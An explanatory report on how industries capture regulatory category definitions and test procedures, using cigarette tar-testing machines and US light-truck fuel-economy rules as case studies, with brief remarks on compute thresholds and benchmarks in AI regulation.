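# How interested parties capture category definitions, and what that means for AI evaluation standards

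## What a category definition does and when it has been captured

A category definition is the rule that decides whether a product falls under a given set of legal duties or tests. Food law has one for peanut butter, fuel-economy law has one for light trucks, and lawmakers have been writing them for AI systems since 2021. The category determines what a firm must do and pay, so firms try to influence what the definition covers. Scholars of regulation call it capture when an industry shifts a rule lastingly away from the public interest and toward its own.

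A category's boundary can greatly affect a firm's costs. Suppose a country regulates the electric carts that carry parcels along pavements. A cart of 500 kilograms or more counts as a vehicle, so its maker must put the model through a $2 million crash test and pay $300 to register each cart sold. A lighter cart counts as equipment and needs only a $2 warning label. A firm expects to sell 10,000 carts of a new model.

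| | Cart of 510 kg | Cart of 490 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Vehicle | Equipment |
| Crash test | $2,000,000 | none |
| Registration | $3,000,000 | none |
| Warning labels | none | $20,000 |
| Total | $5,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per cart | $500 | $2 |

Twenty kilograms, about 4 percent of the cart's weight, are worth $4.98 million to this firm. A pedestrian would hardly feel the difference.

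The 500-kilogram line is a threshold, a number or condition at which a duty begins to apply. Weight is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is meant to address, in this case injuries to pedestrians. A lighter cart can be more dangerous than a heavier one if it is moving faster, because collision energy rises with the square of speed. A 490-kilogram cart at 25 kilometers an hour hits with about 50 percent more energy than a 510-kilogram cart at 20, yet the law exempts the lighter cart. Lawmakers use proxies anyway because an inspector can weigh a cart in a minute but can't measure danger directly.

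AI rules also use proxies. One is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is a legal line drawn at some amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. For scale, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Much of the appeal of training compute is that developers can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, but it measures what went into the model and gives little direct information about what the model can do. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule used to compare AI models, comes closer to measuring ability. It is still a proxy, because a model that does well on those tasks may do worse on others.

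*Categorizing Categorization Research* (Vergne and Wry, 2013), a review of 97 papers in management and sociology, treats a product category as something that producers, buyers and outside audiences come to recognize together once similar products trade in a distinct part of the market. Membership in such a category can be partial. In the late 1980s PepsiCo owned Taco Bell, KFC and Pizza Hut, yet only about a fifth of the financial analysts who specialized in restaurants counted it as a fast-food company, while most saw it as a drinks company. Under a law, an official or a court has to decide whether something is in or out of a category, and the duties then apply in full or not at all. The market's view can still influence the legal one. Ozcan and Gurses, who studied dietary supplements, use the term "category work" for persuading others that a product belongs in a different category.

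### Four routes to a better position

A firm whose product falls on the costly side of a category boundary can gain in four ways. This four-way division is this report's own, and real campaigns often combine them.

- It can rewrite the definition. The cart maker lobbies for a threshold of 520 kilograms, or for an exemption for carts that carry parcels. Success is worth up to $4.98 million on the first 10,000 carts.
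- It can redesign the product to fit the definition. If a lighter frame adds $100 to the cost of each cart, the firm spends $1 million and still comes out $3.98 million ahead.
- It can shape the test. Somebody has to write down how officials weigh a cart. If the procedure allows the maker to take out a 40-kilogram battery first, the 510-kilogram cart registers 470, and no legislator has changed a word of the statute.
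- It can move the decision to another authority. The maker asks for a national equipment agency to take over from city transport departments, expecting gentler treatment.

Banking has real examples of the move to another authority. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes how two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind federally chartered lenders. It also describes banks choosing their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator.

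Redesign differs from the rest because the firm obeys the rule as written. If the public loses by it, the flaw is in the proxy. Redesign raises the question of capture only if the industry also helped set the line where redesign would be cheap. Test procedures probably deserve more suspicion than they get, because few people outside the industry read them.

### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

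By the 1950s, political scientists were describing agencies under the sway of the firms they regulated. The economist George Stigler turned this observation into a theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry can want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitutes (or for complementary products), and fixed prices. Cash is usually the least attractive of these, since every newcomer to the industry will claim a share.

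One of Stigler's main examples is a threshold, the legal weight limit for trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the train. Stigler compared the 48 states and found that limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railroads less. The limit for four-wheel trucks was roughly 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail haul.

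The pattern is suggestive, but safety could also explain it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that states with long rail hauls may simply be thinly populated, so a heavy truck endangers fewer people there. A legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits, and the comparison across states cannot show which explanation is right. The two-station rule in Texas and Louisiana is harder to explain by safety. Later events, however, went against the stronger reading of Stigler. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, removing entry barriers that incumbents should have been able to keep under this theory.

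Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, think that much later research repeated the weakness. Scholars found out who gained from a regulation and inferred that the gainers had designed it. But every regulation moves money from somebody to somebody else, and as the economist Roger Noll observed in 1989, a search for winners is almost certain to succeed. Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly, as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. From that definition they derive three things that anyone alleging capture ought to show, which together make up the three-part test:

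1. A stated public interest. The accuser says what the rule should achieve, in terms definite enough for others to dispute.
2. A shift away from it. The rule, or the way officials apply it, has moved from that purpose toward what the industry wanted.
3. Industry action that plausibly caused the shift. The industry meant to bring the change about, and its efforts were effective enough to account for an appreciable part of it.

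In the cart example, the law exists to reduce injuries. If the agency adopts the procedure of weighing carts without their batteries, heavy carts escape the crash test, and injuries rise, the first two requirements are met. But the official responsible could still have made a mistake, thinking that batteries were detachable cargo. Letters showing that the maker drafted the procedure to get its cart under the weight threshold, and that the agency adopted it over its own engineers' objections, would be strong evidence for the third requirement. If the maker lobbied just as hard and the agency refused, there would be no capture, whatever the letters revealed about the maker's intentions, because the lobbying would not have shifted the rule.

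Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call capture weak as long as a regulation's benefits, minus its ordinary costs and the loss that capture causes, stay above the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Capture is strong once they fall below it. Say the cart law prevents $20 million of injuries a year, costs $8 million, and needs only to break even. A loophole that lets $5 million of injuries back in leaves a net benefit of $7 million, so capture is weak and the sensible response is to close the loophole. A loophole that lets in $15 million leaves the country $3 million a year worse off than it would be with no law. Capture is then strong, and repeal or wholesale replacement starts to make sense. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

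Stigler was thinking mainly of firms that acquire regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss believe that in recent decades firms have more often tried to weaken rules that cost them money. They call this corrosive capture. A category definition can serve either purpose. The cart maker wants its own product out of the vehicle category and may be just as eager to get a competitor's product in.

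### Alleged more often than shown

Carpenter and Moss complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it, and the evidence for some well-known cases has proved weak. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later writers blamed existing stations that did not want new competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record, and Moss and Carpenter describe the evidence for capture as "essentially zero". Listeners and radio manufacturers had also backed the decision. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's critical review of the 2014 book, notes that broadcasters were divided and that some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

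Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, gave interest groups a common definition of capture and asked them about 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. A complaint is therefore poor evidence of capture, but this finding does not clear the agency, because the losers in a captured process would complain too. Heims (2025), in *The limits of regulatory capture*, traced how a British regulator handled payment protection insurance, the product behind one of the largest mis-selling scandals on record. Industry influence explained the regulator's approach only in combination with the regulator's concern for its reputation and its organizational blind spots.

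Wallach calls the stricter definition of capture "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is, and Carpenter and Moss concede that proof is incomplete even for their best candidate, the board that once controlled entry to the American airline business. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter offers a workable substitute, which is to treat the public interest as whatever the legislature set out to achieve in the statute and look for departures from that. This works for category definitions that an agency writes under an older law. But if the industry got its preferred definition into the statute itself, comparing the rule with the statute won't reveal the capture. A critic then has to go back to the purpose that lawmakers gave beforehand, or defend some other account of what the public needs.

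### Interest, access and information

The cart maker has an interest in how the law defines a vehicle, but it also has the crash data and knows how braking distance changes with load. An agency that refused to talk to the firm would probably end up with a worse proxy. If the firm argues that officials should look at speed as well as weight, the argument may be self-serving, but it is also right according to the collision figures given earlier.

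Nolan McCarty's model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* covers the harder case, in which the firm holds most of the knowledge about what a policy will do and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm. Regulators who want to serve the public may then write rules that look friendly to industry, and Moss and Carpenter accept that such rules can be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation. They add that regulators do not depend on firms for information in every field, and cite American drug regulation as one that has overcome this dependence. The risk remains where firms help write the categories. GIS Reports' *The intricacies of regulatory capture* observes that companies can pass on self-serving information when regulators rely on them for technical standards or taxonomies, such as the European Union's rules on what counts as "green". Both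 concerns appear in writing on AI policy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes large technology firms promoting standards that mirror their own internal practices, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) repeats Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without having been captured.

A regulator's closeness to industry can do harm in one case and possibly help in another, even within the same agency. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) recounts how an inspector at the US Federal Aviation Administration apparently warned in 2003 of fatigue cracks in Southwest Airlines planes. The agency did not act on the warning because a senior inspector was on close terms with the airline's management, and agency staff even tipped the airline off about coming inspections. Yet since 1975 the same agency had run programs that let airlines and their staff report safety problems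 in return for a waiver of sanctions. These programs brought in about 900,000 reports, with information that government auditors said the agency could not have found any other way, although a cynic would call them capture too because they gave the industry exactly the leniency it wanted. Reiss claims only that the close relationship did no harm there and possibly helped, not that the reports caused the long fall in fatal accidents, which had many causes.

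## Cigarette tar tests, 1966 to the 2020s

In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, specified how a machine should smoke a cigarette so that laboratories could measure the tar and nicotine in the smoke. CORESTA, a tobacco research organization based in Paris, published a similar method in 1969. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, merged the national methods into one in 1991. Makers used the readings to sell cigarettes as "light", and the European Union still uses the ISO method to determine which cigarettes are legal. The method's main weakness is that a maker can lower the reading with design changes that do little for the smoker.

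### How a machine smokes a cigarette

Under the ISO settings, the machine draws a 35-milliliter puff over two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a study of cigarettes sold in Australia, describes how a glass-fiber pad traps the particles in the smoke. The laboratory weighs the pad, washes it with alcohol and measures the nicotine in the liquid. Tar is the weight of the particles minus nicotine and water. An infrared analyzer measures the carbon monoxide, which passes through the pad as a gas.

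The US National Cancer Institute lists three ways a cigarette maker can lower the tar reading: a filter that traps more smoke, paper that burns faster, and a ring of tiny holes around the filter. The holes, which turned out to matter most, let in fresh air that dilutes each puff. If they supply 80 percent of a 35-milliliter puff, the puff contains 28 milliliters of air and only 7 of smoke.

A smoker who covers the holes and draws 55 milliliters gets 55 milliliters of smoke, nearly eight times as much. The holes are easy to cover because they often sit where people put their lips or fingers. Smokers used to a certain dose of nicotine also take bigger and more frequent puffs when the smoke is thin. Researchers call these adjustments compensation.

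Canada's health ministry uses harsher settings, known as Canadian Intense. In 2018 RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health, tested 100 brands this way and compared the results with the manufacturers' declared ISO figures. Here are the results for three of the brands.

| | ISO | Canadian Intense |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Puff length | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
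| Vent holes | open | blocked |
| Marlboro Prime, tar | 1.0 mg | 26.1 mg |
| Marlboro Prime, nicotine | 0.1 mg | 1.7 mg |
| Marlboro Prime, carbon monoxide | 2 mg | 40 mg |
| Marlboro Red, tar | 10 mg | 24.5 mg |
| Caballero Plain (no filter), tar | 10 mg | 23.7 mg |

Marlboro Prime has a tenth of the tar of Marlboro Red by the ISO method, but slightly more by the Canadian method, which blocks the vents and uses heavier puffing. Caballero Plain's tar rises 2.4-fold from the ISO method to the Canadian one. It has no vents to block, so the rise comes from the heavier puffing alone. Marlboro Prime's tar rises 26-fold, which suggests that blocking its vents accounts for a further factor of about eleven. This estimate is rough because makers mostly declare whole milligrams. The median brand's tar rises 3.1-fold.

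RIVM repeated the measurements with a similar method from the World Health Organization (WHO). In *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), it reports 17 milligrams of tar for Marlboro Prime and 28 for Marlboro Red. The supposedly milder brand measured lower this time, but the ten-to-one ratio had shrunk to less than two to one.

The intense settings also have critics. Hammond, Wiebel and colleagues (2007), in *Revising the machine smoking regime for cigarette emissions*, examined data on 238 Canadian brands and concluded that no alternative, including the Canadian one, represents human smoking or predicts exposure better. Pauwels, Boots and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO*, found that when a machine reproduces some people's puffing patterns, it can yield more than either the ISO or the intense method. RIVM disagrees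 with Hammond and colleagues about realism and wants the intense method in the law, but both groups reject the ISO method as a basis for legal limits. Blocking the vents removes the easiest way to get a misleadingly low number. That seems a good enough reason to prefer the intense method for a limit, even if the result still doesn't show what a smoker inhales.

### From a reading to a "light" cigarette

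Cigarette companies were marketing filters to reassure worried smokers before any official test existed. Their advertising in selected media grew from about $55 million in 1952 to about $150 million in 1959, according to an industry document that the National Cancer Institute (2001) quotes. Women and older smokers switched to filters most readily. A 1966 Philip Morris document identified women, especially young women, as the greatest potential market for a "health cigarette".

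In 1970 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began drafting a rule on tar and nicotine. To avoid it, the big cigarette companies agreed to print ratings from the FTC's test in their advertisements. The Commission shelved the rule, though the agreement had no legal force. In *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that smokers had come to treat the ratings as official and to see low-rated cigarettes as less risky.

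The court also said the ratings meant only that someone who smoked a 10-milligram cigarette and a 5-milligram cigarette in exactly the same way would get about twice as much tar from the first. Because of compensation, people don't smoke them in the same way. Makers nevertheless turned a proxy for comparing cigarettes into a product category with an implied health claim by calling their low-rated brands "light" and "ultra-light". No American statute defined these words, and many smokers believed such brands were safer.

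### Barclay, the cigarette that went too far

Brown & Williamson (B&W), an affiliate of British American Tobacco (BAT), launched Barclay in 1980 and spent $150 million on the launch, more than any company had spent on launching a cigarette before. Barclay was rated at 1 milligram of tar. Ordinary vents mix air with the smoke inside the filter, but Barclay's filter carried the air along four separate grooves to the smoker's mouth, where lips could press the grooves shut or cover their ends. The test machine's holder gripped the filter too lightly to do either.

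Kozlowski, Dreschel and colleagues (2005), in *An extremely compensatible cigarette by design*, searched the companies' internal documents to find out who had known this and when, and collected about 1,200 of interest. In December 1978 the filter's inventor wrote to colleagues about a cigarette with "low deliveries on machine smoking and much higher deliveries when people smoke it". He suggested that collapsing grooves might be the cause, but left this out of his official laboratory notebook for the same days. A planning draft from March 1980, five months before the test launch, proposed making compensation harder if the product drew too much criticism.

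Some of the researchers had a stake in the story. Kozlowski had advised the FTC on the case, a co-author had been one of the FTC's lawyers, and three of the researchers had testified against tobacco companies. The researchers also warn that some documents may be missing. Still, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the inventor's memo.

Four rival companies worked out the trick within weeks. They put Barclay in tighter holders and watched people smoke it, and two of them examined the filter under an electron microscope. Several then considered copying the design. Philip Morris started a development project called Project Grow, but Kozlowski and colleagues found no sign that any copy went on sale. R.J. Reynolds, which usually opposed regulation, complained to the FTC instead. Its staff feared that Barclay would take its customers and that the design would discredit the whole industry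 with governments and doctors.

The FTC reviewed the rivals' studies with outside experts and decided in June 1982 that its machine had mismeasured Barclay. B&W sued and delayed publication. In April 1983 the Commission withdrew the rating and put Barclay's true tar figure at 3 to 7 milligrams.

B&W argued in its defense that the FTC's whole system misled people. Its consultant, Gio Gori, had studied 800 smokers and measured their cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Smokers' cotinine levels differed by only 30 to 40 percent between brands whose nicotine ratings differed sevenfold. B&W was therefore presenting some of the best evidence against the test that its own product's appeal depended on. The judge replied that even a difference of that size could matter for health, and that nobody had shown that a better test was feasible. Gori himself estimated that testing every brand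 by cotinine would take 40,000 people. The court barred the "1 mg. tar" claim but let B&W keep its other slogan, "99% tar free".

B&W changed the filter in 1986 and received a 3-milligram rating. Barclay's market share fell from a peak above 1.2 percent in 1981 to under 0.3 percent in 1990. Competition worked as a check because the rivals had laboratories and a reason to use them, but it worked only against the one firm that had gone further than the rest. The complaint about Barclay did not cover ordinary ventilation holes, which benefited every maker of ventilated cigarettes.

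The American test lasted another quarter century. In November 2008 the FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance and stopped letting companies cite its method. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 then barred "light", "low" and "mild" from cigarette packs and advertising from June 2010, unless regulators approved the claim. Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold.

### Who wrote the international method

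Lawsuits against the industry in the 1990s forced companies to open their files, including those on standards. For *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), Bialous and Yach, both at the WHO's Tobacco Free Initiative, searched documents released after a trial in Minnesota and a settlement with the American states. Their search terms were "ISO", "CORESTA", "Barclay", "compensation and machine smoking", "tar and nicotine deliveries" and the names of important people. They concluded that the industry, working through CORESTA, had a major part in deciding what counted as scientific evidence and in proposing the standards that ISO adopted. They judged that those standards could not guide regulation or support any health claim.

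Their evidence included a 1993 letter from Philip Morris's European research department. It describes CORESTA as "100% controlled by the industry" and puts the industry's share of ISO's tobacco committee at about 80 percent.

Richard Baker, a senior scientist at BAT, replied to Bialous and Yach in 2002 in a journal that the German cigarette industry sponsored. He thanked at least 20 colleagues at other companies for their help. Baker accused Bialous and Yach of quoting documents selectively and out of context, and wrote that tobacco companies made up only 44 percent of the committee. He also said he knew of no case in which the industry had openly told the public that low-tar cigarettes were safer.

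Stan Shatenstein, an editor of the journal that had published Bialous and Yach, replied in *Smoke in the machine*. He pointed out that almost all the remaining members were the industry's partners and suppliers, and that Bialous and Yach had cited an article full of the kind of statements Baker said he had never seen. Shatenstein is openly partisan and Baker worked for a cigarette company, but their accounts of the committee's membership are compatible. Cigarette makers alone accounted for 44 percent of the members, and the share is far higher if the firms that depend on them are included.

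Baker's point about the purpose of CORESTA's work was fairer. The national methods differed in details such as butt length, which shifted tar readings by about 10 percent, and CORESTA organized comparisons between laboratories to make the methods consistent. Regulators also needed a test that gave the same results in different countries. But agreement between laboratories doesn't show whether the machine smokes as people do, and the companies had their own research on that. BAT's scientists studied how smokers adapted when the company modified its cigarettes. Imperial Tobacco, a Canadian company in the same group, destroyed documents that included reviews by BAT's researchers and 47 original studies, most of them on the biological effects of smoke.

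Public-health bodies now have some access to the committee. ISO lists the WHO, the European Commission and an alliance of anti-smoking groups as official liaisons, along with CORESTA and two other trade bodies. In 2018 ISO published its own intense smoking method, with 55-milliliter puffs every 30 seconds and blocked vents, as *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* records. European law kept the older method.

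### The European limit in court

Directive 2014/40, the EU's main tobacco law, limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, and names the ISO standards laboratories must use to measure them. When RIVM tested 100 brands by the Canadian method in 2018, only one stayed below 10 milligrams of tar. In the 2023 tests, no filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands met the tar limit, even though RIVM accepted readings of up to 12 milligrams to allow for measurement error.

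In 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch campaign group, and 14 others asked the Dutch product safety authority to take such cigarettes off the market. The authority refused, and the dispute moved between Dutch and European courts for eight years.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled first, in February 2022. According to its press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Rotterdam District Court had asked whether the directive's reliance on the ISO method was valid under a WHO treaty that requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests. The judges held that the treaty does not forbid all industry participation, and that the industry's role in writing the ISO standards could not by itself invalidate the law. They declined to consider the scientific studies submitted to them because all of them appeared after the directive. The foundation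 won on one point. Because the EU had never published the standards in its Official Journal, they bound companies, which could get copies, but not the general public.

That allowed the Rotterdam District Court to decide in November 2022 that the ISO method failed to reflect how people use cigarettes and that the authority had to act. In *Dutch supervisor on the wrong track with filter cigarettes* (2022), Blenheim expected the ruling to unsettle the industry. Philip Morris, BAT and other makers appealed, as did the authority and the health ministry.

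On April 21, 2026, the European court ruled that the foundation could not demand a different method on the ground that the standards were unpublished. *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the court's press release, explains that all parties to the case had access to the text. The judges added that the public must have free access to standards on which EU law relies, which may also matter for the committees writing European AI standards. On October 13, 2026, the highest Dutch court for such cases annulled the Rotterdam judgment. That decision is final, according to Blik op nieuws in *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*.

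*So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), on the foundation's website, says that the Dutch authority and ministry both agree in principle that the method is inadequate. The court's decision is still easier to defend than that headline suggests. Lawmakers chose the 10-milligram limit together with a gentle test. Even Caballero Plain, which has no vents, fails by a wide margin under the intense one. Switching the method without changing the limit would have banned practically every cigarette on the market, and legislators should make a decision of that size. The European Commission can adapt the measurement methods to new science, as the French National Committee Against Smoking notes in *Cigarette emissions* (2026), and a revision of the directive is on the way.

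### Did the industry capture the test?

Barclay fails the three-part test for capture, despite the damning memo. The public interest was clear enough, since the FTC wanted smokers to be able to compare brands. B&W redesigned its product to suit the machine, and its planners knew what the filter did. But the FTC withdrew the rating and won in court, so B&W secured no lasting change to the rule in its favor.

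The ISO method is a harder case. The directive's stated purpose is a high level of health protection, and the European court said in 2022 that any alternative method would have to suit the way people actually smoke cigarettes. The present limit falls far short of that purpose. It is less clear what has shifted, because the puff settings have hardly changed since the 1960s. But the cigarettes changed, and lawmakers turned a tool for comparing brands into a limit on what smokers may inhale. That can count as a shift, though not the usual kind, in which a lobby rewrites a rule.

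Industry action has the least evidence behind it. The documents show that cigarette companies dominated the bodies that drafted the standard, and that at least some of the companies knew how smokers compensate. This makes it plausible that they kept a convenient test in place. But a federal agency, not CORESTA, first made these settings official. And ISO has offered an intense method since 2018 that the EU has not adopted, so the committee's membership can't be the only obstacle. A firmer conclusion would need records showing that a better method was ready before 2014 and that the industry persuaded ISO or the EU to reject it.

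If it was capture, the label seems to fit Moss and Carpenter's strong form and the limit their weak form. Smokers who chose a "light" brand instead of quitting would have been better off with no rating, and Hammond and colleagues recommended in 2007 that regulators take the numbers off the packs. The European limit does less obvious harm because it doesn't imply to buyers that a brand is safer, and regulators could fix it by adopting a new test method and a matching limit.

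## Light trucks, 1975 to 2026

Since the late 1970s, the United States has required each carmaker to reach a minimum average fuel economy across the new vehicles it sells, with a lower minimum for light trucks than for passenger cars. Congress created these rules, called Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 to save petroleum after the Arab oil embargo. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the minimums and defines the two categories. For model years 1996 to 2004, a company's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon (mpg) and its light trucks 20.7.

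The truck category was meant for vehicles that haul cargo or drive off-road. It covered 19.3 percent of the market in 1975 and now covers about two thirds. Most vehicles in the category now mainly carry people on paved roads. As with cigarettes, the products changed far more than the rule's wording did.

### How NHTSA defined a truck

The 1975 law treats a vehicle as a passenger car if its maker built it "primarily" to carry ten people or fewer, unless it is capable of off-road driving. Congress left the details to NHTSA, which issued its definition in 1977. In a proposal to rewrite that definition, NHTSA (2025) explains that it decided against reading "primarily" as "substantially" because almost every vehicle would then be a car, since even a pickup carries people. It instead read the word as "chiefly" and listed features showing that a vehicle was chiefly for something else.

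A vehicle counted as a truck if it had room for more than ten people, temporary living quarters, an open bed, or more space for cargo than for passengers. It also counted if the owner could remove the seats with no more than simple tools, leaving a flat floor from where the seats had been to the back of the vehicle.

NHTSA included the seat test because of the passenger vans of the 1970s, which were cargo vans with seats added and had the same chassis, springs and suspension. The agency explained in 1977 that removable seats alone did not make such a van a truck, and that being derived from a cargo van also mattered. But the test covered only the seats and the floor, so a vehicle that was not derived from a cargo van could pass.

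Off-road vehicles could qualify as light trucks under separate criteria. They needed four-wheel drive or a loaded weight rating above 6,000 pounds, and they had to meet at least four of five measures of ground clearance.

| Measure | What it describes | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Approach angle | Steepest slope the vehicle can drive onto without its nose touching | 28 degrees |
| Breakover angle | Sharpest crest it can cross without scraping its underside | 14 degrees |
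| Departure angle | Steepest slope it can drive off without its tail touching | 20 degrees |
| Running clearance | Height of the lowest point of the body or frame | 20 cm |
| Axle clearance | Height of the front and rear axles | 18 cm |

NHTSA arrived at these values by comparing vehicles driven only on highways with vehicles also driven off-road. Ford and International Harvester, which made an off-roader called the Scout, commented that the five measurements would adequately distinguish the two kinds. Their comments show that both manufacturers were satisfied with the agency's draft, but are weak evidence that they shaped it.

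### Family vehicles that qualified

Two vehicles for model year 1984 showed how broad the definition of a light truck was. American Motors' new Jeep Cherokee had four doors and a one-piece body like a car's, and it suited suburban families. It counted as a truck because it had four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance. Chrysler's minivans used front-wheel drive and many parts from the company's compact cars, but they counted as trucks because their rear seats came out and left a flat floor. A station wagon that burned the same amount of fuel fell under the much stricter car standard. NHTSA now believes the separate standards led manufacturers to nearly stop making station wagons.

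Chrysler's PT Cruiser, introduced for model year 2001, stretched the light-truck category further. It was a small, tall wagon with a four-cylinder engine, and few buyers would have called it a truck, but it too had removable rear seats and a flat load floor. Because it used less fuel than Chrysler's pickups and large SUVs, each one sold raised the average fuel economy of the company's trucks.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help a company. A company makes 900,000 trucks that get 20 mpg, 900,000 cars that get 27.5, and 100,000 small wagons that get 24. CAFE uses a harmonic average, which averages the fuel each vehicle burns per mile and converts the result back into miles per gallon. If each truck and wagon drives one mile, the trucks burn 45,000 gallons and the wagons 4,167. Together they cover a million miles on 49,167 gallons, or 20.3 mpg.

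A company that misses a standard can owe a fine. NHTSA calculates it by multiplying the shortfall, in tenths of a mile per gallon, by the number of vehicles in that fleet and by a penalty rate, which was $5.50 for many years.

| | Wagons count as cars | Wagons count as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Truck fleet | 900,000 at 20.0 mpg | 1,000,000 at 20.3 mpg |
| Fine against the 20.7 standard | $34.65 million | $22 million |
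| Car fleet | 1,000,000 at 27.1 mpg | 900,000 at 27.5 mpg |
| Fine against the 27.5 standard | $22 million | none |
| Total | $56.65 million | $22 million |

Putting the wagons in the truck fleet saves the company $34.65 million, about $347 per wagon, without reducing any vehicle's fuel use. If removable seats and a flat floor add less than $347 to the cost of a wagon, a company that expects to pay the fine has a financial reason to fit them even if no buyer wants to remove the seats. The actual saving could be smaller because companies can also cover a shortfall with credits from years in which they beat the standard.

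Since model year 2011, NHTSA has given each vehicle a target based on its footprint, the rectangle between the four points where its tires touch the ground. A company's standard is the average of those targets. Small vehicles have stricter targets, so a small wagon no longer helps the truck fleet just by being small. But a truck still has an easier target than a car of the same footprint, so companies still benefit from having a vehicle classified as a truck.

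### A freeze, then a partial correction

In 1994 NHTSA began considering higher truck standards for the years after 1997. Congress stopped it with a spending-bill rider that barred the agency from using its money to change the standards. The first rider covered fiscal year 1996, and Congress renewed it every year through fiscal 2001. Carmakers lobbied for the freeze. The truck standard stayed at 20.7 mpg through model year 2004, while SUV sales grew rapidly.

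The riders preserved the 6.8 mpg gap between the car and truck standards without changing the definition of a truck. That gap gave manufacturers a reason to design vehicles that met the definition.

NHTSA revised the definition once it could act again. From model year 2008, it accepted seats that folded flat instead of coming out, provided the vehicle had three rows as standard. It ended the older removable-seat rule, under which the PT Cruiser had qualified as a truck, after model year 2011. The larger change affected two-wheel-drive SUVs, which manufacturers had been counting as trucks because the four-wheel-drive version of the same model qualified. For model year 2011, NHTSA ended this practice for vehicles rated at 6,000 pounds or less, which moved about 1.4 million SUVs into the car fleet.

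Manufacturers had an obvious way around that correction. NHTSA treats all-wheel drive as four-wheel drive, so they could get a crossover (an SUV built like a car) back into the truck fleet by selling it with all-wheel drive, as long as it met the clearance test. The agency considered changing the definition again in its 2010 and 2012 rules. In 2012 it acknowledged that companies might redesign cars as trucks to get the lower target, but it decided to wait and watch the market.

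### What NHTSA found in the 2024 fleet

In a December 2025 proposal, the agency reported that 68 percent of new light vehicles met the truck definition, though elsewhere in the proposal it put the current share at 64.7 percent. It said most of the vehicles that met the definition could not realistically drive off road and had little value for moving cargo.

NHTSA reached this conclusion by checking every model against every way of qualifying as a truck. Manufacturers' reports for model year 2024 usually contained only the minimum needed to qualify, so the agency added data from owner's manuals, brochures and specification sheets. Of the off-road vehicles that met exactly four of the five clearance measures, 98.9 percent failed on approach angle. The rest belonged to a single model line. About two thirds of the vehicles that met four measures had an approach angle below 20 degrees, and some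 were as low as 14, half the required 28.

A low nose cuts air resistance and saves fuel on the highway, but the nose is the first part of a vehicle to hit a rock or a bank. NHTSA argues that clearance further back is of little use if a vehicle can't get onto an obstacle. The agency concluded that manufacturers had met the other four measures solely to get these vehicles into the truck fleet.

The figures don't quite prove that. NHTSA selected vehicles that met exactly four measures, so every one of them had to fail something. Nearly all of them fail at the front, which shows that the front measure is the hardest to meet. It does not show how high the vehicles would have sat without the rule, since many buyers like a high seat. A better test would be to check whether many models sit just above the 20-centimeter minimum for running clearance and few sit just below it. Buyers' tastes alone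 would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 rule

The proposal contained three changes to the definition, all for model year 2028 onward.

- An off-road vehicle would have to meet all of the clearance measures except axle clearance, which NHTSA would drop. The minimums would stay the same, so the 28-degree approach angle would become compulsory.
- A third row of folding seats would no longer make a vehicle a truck. NHTSA observed that three rows of seats suggest a vehicle for carrying people.
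- A vehicle could qualify through a new "light-duty work factor" of at least 5,500, a weighted sum of the weight it can carry and the weight it can tow, with towing counting for more.

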